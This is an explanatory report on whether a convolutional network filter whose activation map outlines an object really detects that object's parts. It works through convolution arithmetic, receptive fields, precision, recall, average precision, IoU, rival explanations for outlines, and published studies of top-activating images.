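# Does a convolutional filter that outlines an object detect its parts? What the picture shows and how to test the claim

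## What are a convolutional filter, its activation map and a detector?

A convolutional neural network is a kind of program for recognising images. It takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a score for each category it covers, such as "bicycle" or "tabby cat". Its main components are filters. A filter is a small set of weights (for example, nine numbers in a 3×3 square) that the network applies at every position of the image, or of the previous layer's output, to get one number per position. These numbers form a grid called the filter's activation map for that image. Researchers also call a filter a channel or a unit, and an activation map a feature map.

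A training procedure sets the filter's weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the scores are mostly right. Nobody knows in advance what a given filter will respond to, so a common first step in finding out is to overlay its activation map on a photograph in colour. Sometimes the coloured area follows the main object, such as the back and legs of a horse, and people then say that the filter detects the object's parts. One picture is weak evidence for this, because the claim is about how the filter behaves on horses in general and on everything that isn't a horse.

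### One filter, worked by hand

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation. The filter slides across the grid. At each stop the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes the entry for that position in the activation map. Take this 3×3 filter, on a grey image where 0 is black and 1 is white:

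```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

On a flat patch of any brightness *b*, the left column contributes −3*b* and the right column +3*b*, so the sum is 0. Where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right, the left column contributes 0 and the right column 3, so the sum is 3. Where it changes from bright to dark, the sum is −3.

Most networks then apply a rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest alone. Here is one row of an image that shows a bright vertical bar on a dark ground, with each sum printed under the centre of its window:

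```
brightness     0  0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0  0
filter's sum      0  3  3  0  0 -3 -3  0
after ReLU        0  3  3  0  0  0  0  0
```

The finished map marks only the left side of the bar. The interior gives 0 because it is flat, and the right side gives 0 because the rectifier replaces the −3 with 0. *What a Convolution Actually Computes*, an interactive teaching page, therefore says that the rectifier makes edge filters directional. The numbers would be the same whether the bar was a fence post, a table leg or a stripe on a shirt.

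Real filters differ from this one in two small ways. The network usually adds a constant, the bias, to each sum before the rectifier, which raises or lowers the level at which the filter starts to respond. The weights also come from training. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, demonstrates this with an edge filter whose two weights are 1 and −1. The program starts from random weights and adjusts them using only the image and the desired output. After ten rounds, one run reaches 1.04 and −0.93.

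### From pixels to a coloured overlay

The second layer's filters slide over the first layer's maps instead of the image. Each filter has a separate grid of weights for every incoming map, and the network adds the results into a single new map. A second-layer filter with positive weights on a left-edge map and a right-edge map would respond to both sides of the bar. Each later layer combines the maps from the layer before it in the same way.

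*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual outcome as a hierarchy of detectors that corresponds to the way objects break down into parts, parts into patches, patches into textures, and textures into edges. It explains the name "feature map" by saying that high values typically indicate a feature the filter has learned to recognise. That is reasonable as a general tendency, but using the name for a particular filter's output assumes that the filter has learned to recognise a feature, which still has to be shown.

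The receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one number in the map, grows with depth. It is 3×3 pixels for a 3×3 filter in the first layer, 5×5 after a second 3×3 layer and 7×7 after a third. Stacking layers enlarges it slowly, so networks speed up the growth by subsampling. They either move the filter several pixels at a time (the step size is called the stride) or use pooling, which replaces each small window of a map with its largest or average value. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that extra layers add to the receptive field's size, while subsampling multiplies it.

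The other change is that the maps shrink. If the input is *i* numbers wide, the window *k* wide and the stride *s*, and the network pads each side with *p* zeros, the output width is

⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*) / *s*⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Without padding, even a stride of 1 trims the edges: ten layers of 5×5 filters cut a 240×240 picture to 200×200, an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Pooling cuts much faster. A 3×3 pooling window with a stride of 2 takes a map from 55 numbers wide to 27, then from 27 to 13, and from 13 to 6.

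AlexNet is a 2012 network that researchers have analyzed more often than most. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its first layer as having 96 filters of 11×11 weights that move four pixels at a time. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the receptive fields for this design as 19 pixels across after the first pooling step and 195 after the last, on an image about 224 pixels wide. A single number near the top of the network can therefore depend on nearly the whole photograph.

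In practice, the filter's value depends mostly on the middle of that region. To check this, Zhou and colleagues made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, pasted a small random patch over a different spot in each copy, and recorded how much the filter's value changed. After the last pooling step, the region that mattered averaged 72 pixels across in a copy of the network trained on scenes and 70 in a copy trained on objects. Luo and colleagues explain that a central pixel reaches the output by more routes than an outer one. With two 3×3 layers, for example, the pixel at the centre of the 5×5 field has nine routes to the output, and a corner pixel has one. In their analysis, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, and the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

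An activation map may be tiny. The maps from AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer are 13×13, so 169 numbers cover the whole photograph. Neighbouring numbers are 16 pixels apart, so a wheel 30 pixels wide spans about two of them. To lay such a map over the image, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the four nearest values, and then keeps the area above a threshold as the filter's region. Much of the contour's smoothness comes from the interpolation. For a coloured overlay, software assigns each value a colour instead. Plotting tools commonly stretch the scale so that the largest number in that one map gets the hottest colour, even if it is a weak response for that filter.

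### Part, object, texture, concept

A part, in the sense that matters here, is a region of an object that people have a name for. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, use "semantic part" this way and offer wheel and leg as examples. The whole object is the car or the horse. A texture is a surface pattern, such as wood grain or a square grid, and can turn up on any object or on none. "Concept" is the loose word for anything that people can name in an image, so it takes in parts, objects and textures along with much else. When Zhou and colleagues asked paid annotators to sort what filters respond to, they offered six groups:

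- simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue)
- materials and textures (wood, square grid)
- regions and surfaces (road, grass)
- object parts (head, leg)
- objects (car, person)
- scenes (kitchen, corridor)

Labels for objects, parts and colours can overlap in an image. Bau and colleagues, whose photographs are labelled down to the single pixel, give the example of a black pixel on a cat's front leg, which has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A filter that responds there might be responding to any of the three.

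A filter might also respond to something that has no name. Zhou and colleagues point out that the eyes, nose and mouth are parts of a face because of their function, and that the regions most useful for recognising a face could be different. For example, the lower half of a wheel together with the strip of road beneath it is a good clue to a car, but English has no word for that combination. A filter tuned to it would not be a wheel detector.

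A part detector is a filter that fires on most instances of a part and on little else, where "fire" means to give a value above a stated threshold. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ask for the same two properties, high recall and few false positives. Somebody has to choose and write down how high the recall must be and how many false positives are acceptable.

### Keeping score

Suppose there are 100 photographs and 10 of them show a wheel, one wheel each. Count the filter as firing on a photograph if any number in its map exceeds the threshold. There are four possible outcomes, and an invented filter might produce these counts:

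| | Filter fires | Filter does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel present (10) | 8 hits | 2 misses |
| No wheel (90) | 4 false alarms | 86 correct silences |

Precision, the share of firings that land on a wheel, is 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall, the share of wheels on which the filter fires, is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of wheel-free photographs on which it fires, is 4 of 90, or 4.4%. Accuracy is little use here because a filter that never fired would be right on 90 photographs, almost as many as the 94 this filter gets right.

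A low false-positive rate can also make a filter look better than it is. If the rates stay the same but the 10 wheels are spread over 1,000 photographs, the filter still gets its 8 hits but now fires on 44 photographs without a wheel, so its precision drops to 15%. Precision drops only because wheels are rarer, so a quoted precision means little unless the reader knows how common the part was in the test images.

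Papers name these measures differently. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain that one can treat the filter as a classifier and ask how well its firing predicts the wheel, or treat the label "wheel" as a prediction of when the filter will fire. The second approach swaps misses with false alarms, and therefore precision with recall. Oikarinen and colleagues take the second approach, so their "recall" is what this report calls precision, and their "precision" is what it calls recall. Zhou and colleagues use "precision" as defined above, but only over the 60 images that activate a filter most strongly. Gale and colleagues call recall the "hit rate" and the false-positive rate the "false-alarm rate". In the rest of this report, precision is the share of firings that occur on wheels and recall is the share of wheels that make the filter fire, whatever the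 original paper calls them.

Precision and recall are both necessary, as a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows. A unit fires on pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has 100% precision, since everything the unit fires on is an animal, but only 50% recall. The label "dog" has 100% recall but 67% precision. Only "pet" scores 100% on both.

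Precision and recall also move with the threshold. Rank the 100 photographs by the filter's highest value on each, and suppose the wheels stand at places 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 20 and 40. A threshold strict enough to admit only the top three gives 100% precision and 30% recall. One loose enough to admit the top 40 catches every wheel, at 25% precision. Average precision (AP) removes the choice. Go down the ranking and, at each wheel, write down the precision so far:

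1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/5, 5/6, 6/8, 7/9, 8/12, 9/20, 10/40.

The mean of these ten fractions is 0.75, so the AP is 75 out of 100. Published protocols differ slightly in how they smooth the curve. A filter whose values were unrelated to wheels would get an AP of about 14 on average on this set.

The measures above count photographs, so they cannot distinguish a wheel filter from a car filter, because nearly every photograph of a car shows a wheel. Telling the two apart requires checking where in the image the filter fires. Intersection over union (IoU) does this by dividing the area shared by the filter's region and the labelled region by the total area they cover together. In one of the eight hits, the labelled wheel covers 1,000 pixels, the filter's region covers 1,200, and they share 800. Together they cover 1,400, so the IoU is 800/1,400, or 0.57. This is the same calculation as before, hits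 divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, but with pixels instead of photographs.

Studies use IoU in two ways. Bau and colleagues score a filter by adding up the shared areas over a whole collection of images and dividing by the sum of the combined areas. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use IoU on boxes drawn around parts to decide whether each firing counts as a hit, then compute AP from the hits.

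Now suppose the filter's region in the same photograph covers exactly the entire car, which is 10,000 pixels. The region contains every pixel of the wheel, so recall by pixel is 100%, but the IoU with the wheel is 0.10.

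## What does an outline in one image show, and what else could produce it?

Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a brown dog, about 96 pixels long and 64 tall, standing side-on in the middle of a lawn. Someone has overlaid the activation map of one filter from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The red area follows the dog's head, back and legs and stops roughly where the grass begins. The caption reads "this filter detects dog parts".

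The filter produced 169 numbers for this photograph. About 24 of them fall on the dog, and those are higher than the ones on the grass. Nobody has yet tested the filter on a second dog, a cat, or an empty lawn, or checked what the network did with the numbers, but the caption's claim covers all of these.

*Neural Activation Constellations* (2015) treats the maps of a network's last convolutional layer as the scores of many part detectors, and takes one proposed part location from each map. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list several recognition systems built on the same assumption, but object that the observations behind it came mostly from casual inspection of a few images.

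### Other ways to get the same picture

Brightness edges could produce this map. A dark dog on bright grass has a strong edge all the way round, and the edge filter in the previous section would respond to part of it. The map is too coarse for an edge filter to leave the dog's middle blank. No point on a body 64 pixels tall is more than 32 pixels from the outline, and each number near the top of AlexNet depends on a region about 70 pixels across, so every number over the dog has some outline within its region. A filter that responded only to strong edges could therefore fill the dog in, with some spill onto the grass.

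Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show that a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a network's output, can outline an object without reflecting what the network has learned. They compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of a plain edge detector, which uses no network or training, and some looked strikingly similar. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. With two of the methods, the shape of a bird was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks of layers. They call visual inspection "a poor guide" to whether a map depends on the network. However, some methods passed the test, and saliency maps differ from the raw output of one filter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the same check on its own saliency maps, which changed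 a great deal, as they should.

A filter for fur would also produce this outline, because fur covers the dog from nose to tail and stops where the grass starts. Such a filter would presumably respond to a sheep or a rug as well. A filter for the colour brown would produce the outline too. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked people what AlexNet's fifth-layer filters responded to. About 10% of the filters, averaged over object classes, responded consistently to something other than a part or the background, most often a colour or texture.

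A filter might also respond to anything that stands out from its background. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) used an untrained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, with random weights. They added up all 2,048 maps from its last layer, kept the positions above the average and drew a box around them. The box matched the main object, with an IoU of at least 0.5, in 48.2% of photographs from ImageNet, the standard labelled collection for training such networks. Training raised this to 51.9%, while always guessing the whole image gave 38.8%. So most of the trained network's improvement over guessing the whole image was already present with random weights.

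They conjecture that backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects, and that the rectifier sets smooth regions to zero more often as the layers accumulate. Consistent with this, replacing the rectifier with an arctangent function, which levels off at high values, cut the untrained network's score to 36.6%. Some backgrounds are heavily textured, though, such as a lawn in focus. The result also concerns the sum of 2,048 maps, and one random filter may do much worse. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can trace an object before any training.

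A map can also match the object because of where the object sits, since people put the thing they are photographing in the middle. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that most ImageNet categories are strongly centred, with the labelled boxes filling about half the image on average. A map that was always high in the middle would therefore land on the object much of the time. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) tested such a map, a round blob at the centre that ignores the picture. On ImageNet it scored 48.9 out of 100 for finding the object, compared with 62.4 for class activation maps, which combine a trained network's last-layer maps using the weights for one category. On a collection of bird photographs, the blob scored 55.9 and class activation maps scored 70.8.

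A real filter could behave like the blob if it had information about position. In principle it has none, because it applies the same weights everywhere. But most networks pad the image with zeros, so a filter near the border has zeros under part of its window, and later layers can build on that. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) identifies this padding as the key source of position information. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) identifies individual channels that encode position, including some that activate for the left part of the image. A filter that responded only to the centre would produce a blob that did not follow the legs. But on a coarse map, a preference for the centre combined with a weak response to edges or fur could produce a fairly convincing outline.

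The filter could even be responding to a single part, such as the dog's nose. Suppose each number depends mainly on a region 64 pixels across. Neighbouring numbers are 16 pixels apart, so the nose lies inside the regions of four numbers across and four down. It could therefore raise 16 numbers, while the whole dog covers only 24. The response would be strongest where the nose is at the centre of a number's region and would fade outwards, because Luo and colleagues describe a pixel's influence as falling off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve. They also found that in some networks the effective region starts small and grows during training, which would spread the response further around the nose.

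The response may not even peak on the part that causes it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues saw such offsets. When they used the raw receptive fields of the best fifth-layer filters as part detectors, the mean AP over 105 parts was 6.1. It rose to 19.0 after they trained a correction that moved and resized each box to fit the part. This explanation fits a dog that is curled up or facing the camera better than one standing side-on, whose tail is far from its nose.

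Finally, there is the stretched colour scale from the previous section. One common version, min–max rescaling, replaces each value *v* with

(*v* − min) / (max − min),

where min and max come from that one map. Suppose the filter's values run from 0.1 to 0.6 on the dog photograph and from 0 to 14 on a photograph of a fire hydrant. A value of 0.5 on the dog becomes 0.8, and so does a value of 11.2 on the hydrant, so both appear in the same shade of orange. Anyone shown only the dog would have no idea that the filter responds over twenty times as strongly to hydrants. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) applies this rescaling to a centred blob of its own, which then spans the full range from 0 to 1 like any other map. Rescaling doesn't create the outline, but it removes the information about whether the outline matters.

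These explanations can combine. A filter may respond a little to both edges and fur, and the person who made the picture may have chosen that filter from 256 because its image looked good.

### Why a smaller patch would be better evidence

If the red area had covered only the dog's head, fewer rival explanations would remain. Fur could not easily explain that result, since the fur continues down the back. A general response to foreground or a preference for the centre could not easily explain it either, since the head is at one end of the dog. The filter might still be responding to dark round things, such as an eye.

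The full outline rules out none of these. The map is also high on both head and leg, so it doesn't distinguish them. The outlined region's IoU with the head would be low, as it was for the car-shaped region and the wheel in the previous section. The plural in "dog parts" makes this easy to miss. A filter that responds equally to head, leg and tail doesn't distinguish parts, and the natural guess is that it responds to dogs.

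The guess that the filter detects the whole object is worth taking seriously, because such filters are common. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) compared the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network with labelled images. The units matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, the counts were 28 and 25. So an outline from the last layer is, if anything, more likely to come from an object filter than from a part filter.

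### What "detects a part" claims

Take the more specific caption "this filter detects dog heads". It bundles together five claims:

1. The filter responds to the head in this photograph.
2. It fires on little else.
3. It fires on most dog heads.
4. It fires because of the head, and not because of something that usually comes with a head.
5. The network uses the response.

The outline supports the first claim only loosely, because the filter also responds to the rest of the dog. None of the other claims follows from it, and each claim can be true while the next is false.

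A filter that responds to this head can also respond to many other things. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers pictures that a program had generated to excite one AlexNet filter as much as possible, and the volunteers labelled the filter "dogs". The photograph that excited it most was of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average response was "monitor". Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe another filter that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They suspect that these parts share a stimulus that people don't recognise.

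A filter can also fire almost only on dog heads and still miss most of them, for example if it responds only to black dogs in profile. There is some evidence that filters specialize like this. In the Gonzalez-Garcia experiments, the best single fifth-layer filter for cow heads had an AP of 24.6, while a combination of 34 filters reached 41.7. Gonzalez-Garcia et al. interpret this to mean that different filters learn different appearances of the same part.

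Either the second or the third claim can be false while the other is true. For 71 of the 105 parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a combination of filters that caught more than half the instances, with no limit on false positives. Only 34 parts had a combination with an AP above 30, a score that also penalises false positives. Dog heads were among the best covered, with a combination that caught as many as 80% of them, but that figure doesn't measure how often the same filters fire elsewhere.

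A filter that passes both counts, firing on most dog heads and on little else, may still be responding to collars. If nearly every dog in the collection wears a collar and nothing else does, the counts for "dog head" and "collar" will be almost the same. Networks do rely on features that accompany an object, such as its background. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, shrank them to 56 pixels across and pasted them into the centre of a background. A ResNet-50 recognised 38.6% of them when the background came from the object's own photograph (with the original object painted out) and 8.7% when it came from a random one. This experiment tested the whole network, so it doesn't show how often a single filter depends on such features.

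Even a filter that responds to heads because they are heads could have little effect on the network's output, if later layers give it almost no weight or get the same information from other filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues judged by eye that about 18 of the 256 fifth-layer filters, on average, responded to parts of a given kind of object. They also measured which filters noticeably affected the network's score for that object and found about nine, of which about four were part filters. So roughly 14 of the 18 part filters made little difference on their own. About 18% of the influential filters responded to nothing that people could name, so a filter can affect the score without detecting any part.

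### How good a detector has to be

Gale and colleagues consider several standards for calling a filter an "object detector". The strictest is perfect separation, which means that at some threshold the filter fires on every image of the category and on no others. A more relaxed standard requires a threshold that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They accept that someone might defend a still lower standard, and call the choice "a terminological point". But they think a unit should do better than the best one they found in AlexNet's hidden layers, which avoided false alarms only when the threshold was so high that it caught 8% of its category.

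They are right that no experiment can settle what "detector" should mean, but experiments can establish the counts, and including them in a caption would leave little to argue about. The relaxed standard, like precision, also depends on how common the thing is. At the same threshold, the previous section's wheel filter meets the standard on the 100 photographs but fails it on the 1,000.

The effect can be much larger on a real collection. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* reports a unit that separates ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from its other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes on which the unit fires and the share of non-aeroplanes on which it doesn't. Suppose for simplicity that both rates are 85.6%, and that 100,000 images are spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The unit then fires on 171 of the 200 aeroplanes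 and on about 14,400 other images, or 84 for every aeroplane it detects. A stricter threshold might lower that ratio, but the unit would then miss more aeroplanes. The unit could therefore fairly be called an impressive aeroplane detector, even though about 99% of the images it fires on contain no aeroplane.

### What looking is good for

Looking at maps is still useful, because it takes little effort and can find most of the parts that measurement finds. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared judgement by eye with measured AP on the same 105 labelled parts. Two annotators looked at each filter's ten strongest responses for each kind of object, and they picked out 24 of the 34 parts that had passed the AP test. Of the ten they missed, only two were clear failures. The other eight were arguably quirks of labelling, such as "torso", where the annotators preferred "back" or "belly", and "left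 side of a bus", which is hardly a part.

The annotators credited the network with 59 of the labelled parts, including 35 that had not passed the AP test. The two methods differ in more than strictness, since the AP test used combinations of filters and the annotators judged one filter at a time. But the researchers attribute the extra parts to the annotators seeing only each filter's ten best images, which makes it easier for a filter to pass.

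The annotators also named 29 further parts, such as a dog's forehead and a car's grille, that a test against the existing labels could not have found. One image of a dog on a lawn provides much less evidence than ten images per filter, but it can also suggest what to test. The filter might be responding to fur, edges, the foreground, position or the head, and a few ordinary photographs of rugs, bicycles and off-centre dogs would make some of these explanations less likely.

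## Is it enough to look at the images where the filter responds most strongly?

The usual next step is to run the dog filter over a large collection of photographs, rank them by its highest value on each, and look at the first few dozen, known as the filter's top-activating images. If they all show dogs' heads and have nothing else obvious in common, the filter probably isn't responding to fur in general or to whatever is in the middle of the picture, because the images would then also include sheep, rugs and unrelated objects in the middle of the picture.

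Zeiler and Fergus (2014) introduced an early procedure for visualising what activates each filter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues criticise their work, among others, for relying on a few images. Researchers still use top-activating images, though. *DUNE* (2026), which tries to separate the different things that one unit responds to, calls them "a common starting point". In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), an AI model that handles both pictures and text replaces the human viewer. It receives the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activate a unit most strongly, and classifies the unit as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones.

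For each unit in their scene-trained and object-trained copies of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the region where it responded. A worker named the theme that the images shared, then marked the ones that didn't fit. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores, which the worker had to reject before submitting. The unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted the theme.

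One unit near the top of the scene network got the label "legs" with a precision of 96%, another got "lamps" with 84%, and a third got "shrubs" with only 54%. Precision here is the share of images that fit the label, and it doesn't measure agreement between people. The worker who judged the fit had also just chosen the label, which makes a high score easier to get. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues included only those when they counted how many units responded to parts, objects, textures and so on. Gale and colleagues treat the 75% line as Zhou's definition of an object detector.

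### Precision at the very top

If the threshold is the value of the 60th image, Zhou's score is the filter's precision at that threshold. This threshold is very strict, since the top 60 photographs in a collection of 700,000 are fewer than one in 10,000.

The score contains no information about recall. Any legs that the "legs" unit missed are somewhere below the 60th place, and nobody looked there.

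In a later test, Zhou and colleagues looked further down the ranking. They matched the workers' labels to the categories in SUN, a database with 8,220 fully annotated scenes, and computed average precision, which accounts for recall. Among the examples they show, the scores were 81.1 for beds, 36.2 for sofas and 12.7 for wardrobes. They regard the high scores as strong evidence that the units detect those objects, which seems fair for beds. But the wardrobe label, which came from the images with the strongest responses, describes the unit's response to the whole collection rather poorly.

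### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues give the clearest example of how the top-ranked images can differ from the rest. Their unit, fc6.1199, is in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. It takes in the whole output of the last convolutional stage and gives one number per photograph, whereas a convolutional filter gives a map. The counting works the same way for both.

They recorded its value on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs with the highest values, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, a precision of 98%, which is far above the 75% threshold.

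The collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are 4.8% of them. A perfect Monarch detector would also have scored 4.8%, because the top 60 can hold at most 60 Monarchs, so the low percentage isn't evidence against the unit. But the top 60 don't show how the unit responds to the other 1,182 Monarchs. Its values across all the Monarchs ranged from zero to the maximum of 95, with an average of about 39, and 72 Monarchs gave exactly zero.

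Gale and colleagues looked for a more useful threshold, the one with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A unit that fires at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This unit's best score was 0.82, which is good, but they report that over 99% of the images above that threshold were false alarms. They conclude that calling the unit a butterfly detector is a mischaracterisation.

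The 99% in Gale and colleagues' results is the share of the unit's firings that are wrong, or 100% minus precision. It is easy to misread because their methods section uses "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 99%, informedness could not be higher than 0.01.

Their other numbers put a limit on the false-positive rate. A unit that gives zero for 72 Monarchs can catch at most 1,169 of them, or 94.2%. With informedness at 0.82, the false-positive rate is then at most 12.2%. The two thresholds compare as follows:

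| | Threshold at the top 60 | Threshold with the best informedness |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchs on which the unit fires | 59 of 1,241 | at most 1,169 of 1,241 |
| Other images on which it fires | 1 of 720,295 | at most about 88,000 of 720,295 |
| Recall | 4.8% | at most 94.2% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0001% | at most 12.2% |
| Share of firings that are wrong | 1.7% | at most 98.7% |

By this arithmetic, "over 99%" is slightly too high, but the difference is unimportant. Precision is 98% at one threshold and around 1% at the other, for the same unit and the same butterflies.

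Most of that collapse comes from the rarity of Monarchs, which make up one photograph in 581. A unit that fired at random would be wrong 99.8% of the time. If half the photographs were Monarchs, the butterfly unit, with a recall of 94.2% and a false-positive rate of 12.2%, would be wrong only about 11% of the times it fired. The aeroplane unit in the previous section had the same problem.

So the unit's value carries a lot of information about whether a photograph shows a Monarch, but in a collection like ImageNet, a photograph that makes the unit fire is still unlikely to show one. Gale and colleagues say the unit responds to some unknown features that occur more often in Monarchs than in other categories. That description fits both facts and seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the top 60 images suggest.

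Comparing averages instead of top images doesn't solve the problem. Gale and colleagues also computed a selectivity index, which is the difference between a unit's average response to a category and its average response to everything else, divided by the sum of the two averages. The butterfly unit scored 0.92, so its average response to Monarchs was 24 times its average response to other images. It could score this high despite tens of thousands of false alarms because the great majority of other images produced a response of zero, which kept their average low.

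### Ten images from one kind of object

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had two annotators judge convolutional filters by eye. Their experiment is closer to the case of a filter and a dog's head than the example of a fully connected unit that responds to butterflies. It covered 16 kinds of object and the 256 filters in the fifth layer of a version of AlexNet adapted to detect objects. For each pair of filter and object, an annotator saw the ten examples of that object on which the filter responded most strongly. The pictures were dark except where the filter was active, and a green square marked where its response peaked.

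The annotator had to say whether the bright areas covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten pictures and, if so, name it. The possible answers were a part, the background, something else, no, and not sure. The two annotators divided the 4,096 questions between them.

On average, 7% of the filters matched a part of the object. Another 3% matched background, such as grass or road, and 10% matched something else, including colours, textures, pieces of a part, several parts together, and regions that straddled a part and the background. The other 80% or so responded to nothing the annotators could identify. An untested filter from this layer is therefore unlikely to be a part detector, even by a fairly generous standard.

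The standard is lenient partly because the ten pictures all show the same kind of object. A filter can qualify as a "horse leg" filter by responding more to legs than to the rest of the horse, and the experiment doesn't test how it responds to a table leg or a tree trunk. The pictures are also the ten that the filter responds to most strongly, as in Zhou's experiment.

Large parts are also easier to hit by chance. If a filter's peaks land on the horse at random and the torso fills 40% of the horse, at least seven of ten peaks will hit the torso in about 5.5% of cases, so about 14 out of 256 such filters would pass by luck. For a part that fills a fifth of the object, the chance is below one in a thousand. Luck therefore doesn't explain a filter that finds ears or hooves, but a claim that a filter detects torsos needs a comparison with chance before anyone believes it.

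The two annotators also differ. Each repeated one kind of object from the other's half, and they chose the same answer on 79% of these questions. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this high, but because most answers are "no", two people answering at random in roughly the overall proportions would agree about 66% of the time. The averages over thousands of questions are probably sound, but one annotator's label for a single filter is less reliable.

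All this leniency helps explain why 59 labelled parts passed by eye and only 34 passed the AP test. For most of the parts that passed only by eye, the filter presumably behaves like a milder version of the butterfly unit, responding to the part in its top ten images but less consistently in the rest.

### Images made to order

A collection may not contain the picture that a filter would respond to most strongly, so some researchers use a program to make one. The program starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to raise the filter's value. Without further constraints, this process tends to produce noise that people can't interpret. Gale and colleagues therefore used a method that searches only among the pictures that a separate image-generating network can produce, and favors realistic pictures as well as high filter values.

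They made 100 such pictures for each of 3,299 units and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel. Five or six volunteers looked at each panel and said whether the pictures had an object, an animal or a place in common, and what it was. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 11 of the 256 units (4.3%) in the fifth convolutional layer and 3.1% of the units in the first fully connected layer. In the output layer, where each unit stands for one named category, the figure was 59.3%.

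The output layer is a useful check on the method because every unit there has a category. When volunteers consistently saw an object in a unit's pictures, their name for it matched the category about 95% of the time, so the pictures can work. But the pictures failed to convey the category for about 40% of the units. If they fail equally often in the fifth layer, which is only a guess, the share of units there with a recognisable object would still be small, at about 7% instead of 4.3%.

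The result also concerns objects more than parts, so the 4.3% is not the share of part detectors. The researchers told volunteers to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, and volunteers who saw a panel full of legs might answer "no" or name an animal.

Even a clear synthesised picture may be a poor guide to how a filter responds to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examined pictures made for the last layer of Inception-V1, another image-recognition network. Most of the network processed these pictures very differently from natural images. A filter can therefore respond strongly to both kinds of image for different reasons.

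### Can people predict the response to a new image?

A viewer who has understood a filter from its top images should be able to predict which new images will excite it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested this by showing participants images that strongly excited a filter and asking which of two new images would also excite it. Participants were right 92% of the time after studying natural photographs, and did clearly worse after studying synthesised pictures.

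This means that people do learn something from top images that carries over to new ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) ran a similar task on nine networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger training datasets made units easier to predict.

But choosing between two images is easier than it looks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that participants in these experiments also see the images that excite the unit least, so they can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. To measure this effect, they replaced the top images with images from the exact middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which should be almost useless. Participants still got 60.0% right for units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes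 an image as a set of patches. The earlier study's score of 83% for ResNet-50 is therefore about 23 points above what participants achieve with almost useless images, compared with 33 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Colin and colleagues then designed a task that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw nine top images, heatmaps of where the feature responded in each, and one synthesised picture. They clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to appear. A click on a place with an average response scored 50, and a click on the place with the strongest response scored 100. The median scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86.

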